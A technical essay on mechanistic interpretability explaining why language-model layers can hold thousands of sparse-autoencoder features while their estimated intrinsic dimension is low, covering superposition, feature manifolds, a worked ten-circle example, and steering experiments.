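Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a network's activations represent, find thousands of features in layers whose estimated dimension is in the tens. A feature is a property of the input, such as the month a text mentions or whether its language is Arabic. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports a peak TwoNN estimate of about 19 for GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with 24,576 candidate features for the same model. Both numbers can be right, because a layer may be able to represent thousands of features while any one input uses only a few. Intrinsic dimension depends on how many ways a representation can vary near a given point, not on the total number of features.

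### Representations as sums of features

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each representation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector belongs to one latent, and training keeps most latents at zero for any given input. In this simplest picture, a feature is a single direction, and only its strength varies.

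Many features also have a value. A text may mention a month, but it matters which one. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, use a model that allows for this:

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f \in F(x)} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x)$$

Here $\Psi(x)$ is the representation of input $x$, $F(x)$ is the set of features present in it, $\rho_f(x)$ is the strength of feature $f$, and $v_f(x)$ is a vector of length 1 that encodes its value. As the value changes, $v_f$ moves over a feature manifold, such as a loop for the months or a curve for the years. (According to Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, such loops and lines arise because how often two months or years occur together depends mainly on the time between them.)

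A layer with 4,096 units has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it may represent many more features than that. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that researchers have extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model whose layers have orders of magnitude fewer dimensions. The proposed explanation is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the study that extracted those features, defines as a layer linearly representing many more features than it has dimensions.

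Superposition works if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016. If we read one feature by projecting the representation onto its direction, 50 other features active at strength 1 add an error of about $\sqrt{50/4096} \approx 0.11$. This is small compared with the feature's own strength of 1, but with 100,000 other active features the error would be about 4.9, too large to read the feature reliably. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, when few features are active, a layer can store an exponential number of them that linear probes can read.

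A feature manifold spans more linear dimensions than a single direction does. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish each manifold's intrinsic dimension from the number of linear dimensions it spans. A circle, for example, has intrinsic dimension 1 but spans 2 linear dimensions. In their version of the model, superposition begins when the linear dimensions of all the features add up to more than the layer's width. They use the model as a working abstraction and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

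### A worked example with ten circles

Suppose a layer has 20 units and ten features, each a circle of radius 1 in its own plane. Every input activates three features at random, at fixed strength, and gives each a random angle. Once we know which three are active, three angles locate the representation, so each combination of features forms a three-dimensional set that spans six linear dimensions, two for each circle. There are 120 such combinations, and together their sets span all 20 dimensions.

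The squared distance between two representations depends only on the features they share:

$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = 6 - 2\sum_{\text{shared } f} \cos(\theta_f - \phi_f)$$

where $\theta_f$ and $\phi_f$ are the two angles of feature $f$. Two points from the same combination can be arbitrarily close, but points from different combinations are always at least $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The table gives the approximate estimates that this formula implies for random samples of three sizes.

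| Measure | 1,000,000 points | 10,000 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Levina-Bickel, corrected, 20 neighbours | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| GRIDE, 16th and 32nd neighbours | 3 | 28 | 6 |
| Linear dimension | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Participation ratio | 20 | 20 | 17 |

With a million points, a point's neighbours all come from its own combination, and the three nearest-neighbour estimators agree on 3. With 10,000 points, each combination has only about 83, and on average about five of them lie within $\sqrt{2}$ of a given point. TwoNN still measures distances within one combination. GRIDE uses two neighbours that both lie just beyond $\sqrt{2}$, the distance at which points from 21 other combinations start to appear. The number of neighbours rises sharply there, so GRIDE overestimates the layer's dimension. With 100 points, most combinations have one point or none, and all the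 estimates reflect how different combinations are arranged.

Local PCA would give a dimension of 3 on small patches, 6 on neighbourhoods that cover a whole combination, and up to 20 on larger neighbourhoods. A spanning tree would also give 3 in a large sample, because only 119 of its links join different combinations.

Suppose a wider layer has 10,000 such features, again with three active at a time. In a dense enough sample, the estimate would still be 3. But there are about 167 billion combinations, and a sample of 10,000 inputs would almost certainly contain no combination twice. If real layers resemble this model, their estimates probably come from similarly sparse samples. However, real features do not combine at random. Related texts share many of them, which makes close neighbours more common.

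If the strengths can vary, each active feature adds one more dimension, so the local dimension rises from 3 to 6. If a strength can also reach zero, the sets for different combinations of features touch, and together they form a stratified space.

### Distance along a feature manifold

The sum model does not specify how the vectors for different values of a feature are arranged. Modell and colleagues derive part of this arrangement from two assumptions. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as the number of days between two dates.

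The first assumption is that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously. The feature manifold then has the same topology as the set of values, so a cycle of values forms a loop and an interval forms a curve with two ends. The second assumption is that, for values a short distance $\delta$ apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors is $g(\delta^2)$, where $g$ is smooth and decreasing at zero.

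Identical values have a similarity of 1, so $g(0)=1$. For small $\delta$, the distance between the two vectors, which have length 1, is therefore

$$\lVert v - v'\rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2g(\delta^2)} \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;\delta$$

Every short step along the manifold is thus longer than the corresponding step between values by the same factor. Adding up the steps gives the theorem:

$$L(\text{path on the manifold}) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L(\text{path through the values})$$

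The lengths match however the manifold bends through the layer. Straight-line distances need not match.

Modell and colleagues checked the theory on the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using an SAE to separate the years from other features. They measured distances along the manifold through a nearest-neighbour graph, as in the geodesic method. The years lay along a curve almost exactly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, which supports the first assumption. But recent years were farther apart, so distance along the curve was not proportional to the number of years.

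Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. With this scale, the correlation between the two kinds of distance was 0.99. On it, 1998 and 1999 are about six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. The better fit is weaker evidence for the second assumption than it looks, because they chose this scale after the first had failed, and for any smooth curve, some way of spacing the values makes the distances match. The theorem is easier to test when we fix the distance in advance. They did this for dates, using embeddings from an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors, and the correlation was 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker.

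These tests require isolating the feature. The cosine similarity of two complete representations depends on all their active features, so it cannot show how far apart two dates are if the texts also differ in other ways. In the tests on OpenAI's embeddings, Modell and colleagues kept only the first few principal components. They also warn that users often have to remove shortcuts from the neighbour graph by hand.

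Feature manifolds often span more linear dimensions than their intrinsic dimension requires. Modell and colleagues suggest that this helps the next layer, which starts with a linear operation. A feature that lies along a curve must span $p+2$ linear dimensions for that operation to compute any polynomial of degree $p$ in the feature's value. The number of linear dimensions can also fall with depth. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found that the vectors encoding patch position in the image model DINOv2 spanned many directions in early layers but only a plane in the last ones. Two numbers, row and column, determine a patch's position in every layer, so the feature's linear dimension fell much further than its intrinsic dimension could.

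### Leaving the manifold

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a case where they knew the values exactly. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. They call the model's inferred distribution its "belief".

Representations recorded at the commas, where the model predicts the next number, formed a smooth, strongly curved line when the lists had means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. Lists with a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200 produced another. Similar curves appeared in other Llama models and in the OLMo and LFM families.

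Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the inferred mean by editing last-layer representations. The standard method moves a representation in a straight line by adding a fixed vector, here part of the difference between the average representations for means of 700 and 300. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the standard deviation of the predictions was much larger than 100. When the researchers instead moved the representation along a curve fitted through the averages, the mean shifted and the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

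A straight path can fail when, for example, a feature's values lie on a circle, because the line between two opposite points passes through the centre, which represents no value of the feature. In the experiment, however, the straight path may not have left the set of possible representations altogether. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predictions also widened for about 300 tokens before narrowing again. The edited representations may therefore resemble those the model produces when the mean is uncertain, though Sarfati and colleagues interpret them as lying off the manifold.

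The study also found that the sum model does not fit the mean and the standard deviation. If they were separate features, adding the shift for one to the shift for the other would predict the representation for any pair of values, but these predictions missed the true positions. The two quantities seem to form one curved, two-dimensional sheet rather than a sum of two curves. A dimension estimate could not have distinguished these cases, because it should be 2 in both.

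### Dimension and features in the same layer

Few studies measure a layer's dimension and its features on the same activations. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) come close in *Priors in Time*. Using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated the dimension of the representations at a fixed position across many texts, then repeated this for later positions. The estimate rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change over time. They conclude that later tokens need more concepts to describe them, whereas standard SAEs assume that the number of concepts needed stays about the same.

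They also prove that if the representations near a point have more than $K$ dimensions, an accurate SAE with $K$ active latents must use different latents for neighbouring points, because a fixed set of $K$ latents can produce only a flat set of at most $K$ dimensions. This limit may rarely matter in practice. One GPT-2 SAE that Dalili and Mahdavi examined has about 60 active latents per input, far more than the estimated dimension of 19. Even then, curvature can force the SAE to switch latents, because a single curve may span more than 60 linear dimensions.

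The number of SAE latents is a poor estimate of the number of features. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B cover a feature manifold with many latents, each responding to a small region, such as one day of the week. To reconstruct a manifold, they needed many more latents than the number of linear dimensions it spans. Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 latents in Mistral-7B that respond to the names of the twelve months. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that an SAE may use latents to cover a common manifold in finer detail instead of representing rarer features.

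*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) weights latents by their importance to try to correct for uneven use. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes, and the weighting reduced this to 5,600 effective features. Across layers, the effective count rose early, fell in the middle and then rose again. The paper compares this with the hump in intrinsic dimension that Ansuini and colleagues found in image classifiers, but similar curves from different networks are weak evidence that feature count and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together.

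Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether different inputs to GPT-2 use different directions. They divided representations from layer 7 into 256 clusters and found 16 main directions in each. Rebuilding each new representation from up to 16 of these local sets captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for 256 directions shared by all inputs. The result fits the worked example, in which each combination of features has its own small set of directions. It also fits *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which models a layer as many local regions, each with a few directions of its own, rather than as a sum of global features.

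Linear measures can be even less informative about features. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in some models a few huge activations put up to 99.9% of the variance on one principal component. The linear dimension of such a layer is 1, no matter how many features it has.

Some studies apply the same estimators to a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses the Levina-Bickel formula on the latents' vectors. The resulting estimate describes how the latents are arranged, not how the layer's representations vary.

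### What the dimension can constrain

A layer's dimension does not determine how many features the layer has, what shapes they have, or which ones are active. In the example, the dimension is 3 with either ten features or 10,000. Three circles, three directions of varying strength and a single three-dimensional feature also all have the same dimension. Even a visible circle may be one feature or several. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that separate features for the twelve months can form a circle merely because neighbouring months tend to be active together.

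Other measurements of the activations do not fully determine how many features a layer has either. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), whether a layer has more features than dimensions depends on which features one lists, how much error one tolerates and what kind of decoder one allows.

The dimension can limit how many features vary at once. Under the sum model, if the true local dimension is 20, the active features have at most 20 independent ways to vary between similar inputs. If each feature contributes at most two, such as an angle and a strength, at least ten features must vary. The 60 active latents in GPT-2 would then have to depend on one another, as they would if several covered the same manifold. Alternatively, the estimate of 19 could be too low, as nearest-neighbour estimates often are.

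A low dimension also limits which edits to a representation are safe. If the representations in a layer of 4,096 units lie on a 20-dimensional manifold, a random change has on average only 20/4,096, or about 0.5%, of its squared length along the manifold, and the rest is perpendicular to it.

A direct test of the sum model would use sentences with blanks for quantities such as a temperature, a price and a date. Researchers could vary one quantity, then two, then all three, with enough sentences to sample each set densely. If the quantities vary independently, the estimated dimension should rise from 1 to 2 to 3. To test whether the features add, researchers would also have to check, as Sarfati and colleagues did, whether the shift caused by one quantity stays the same when another changes.
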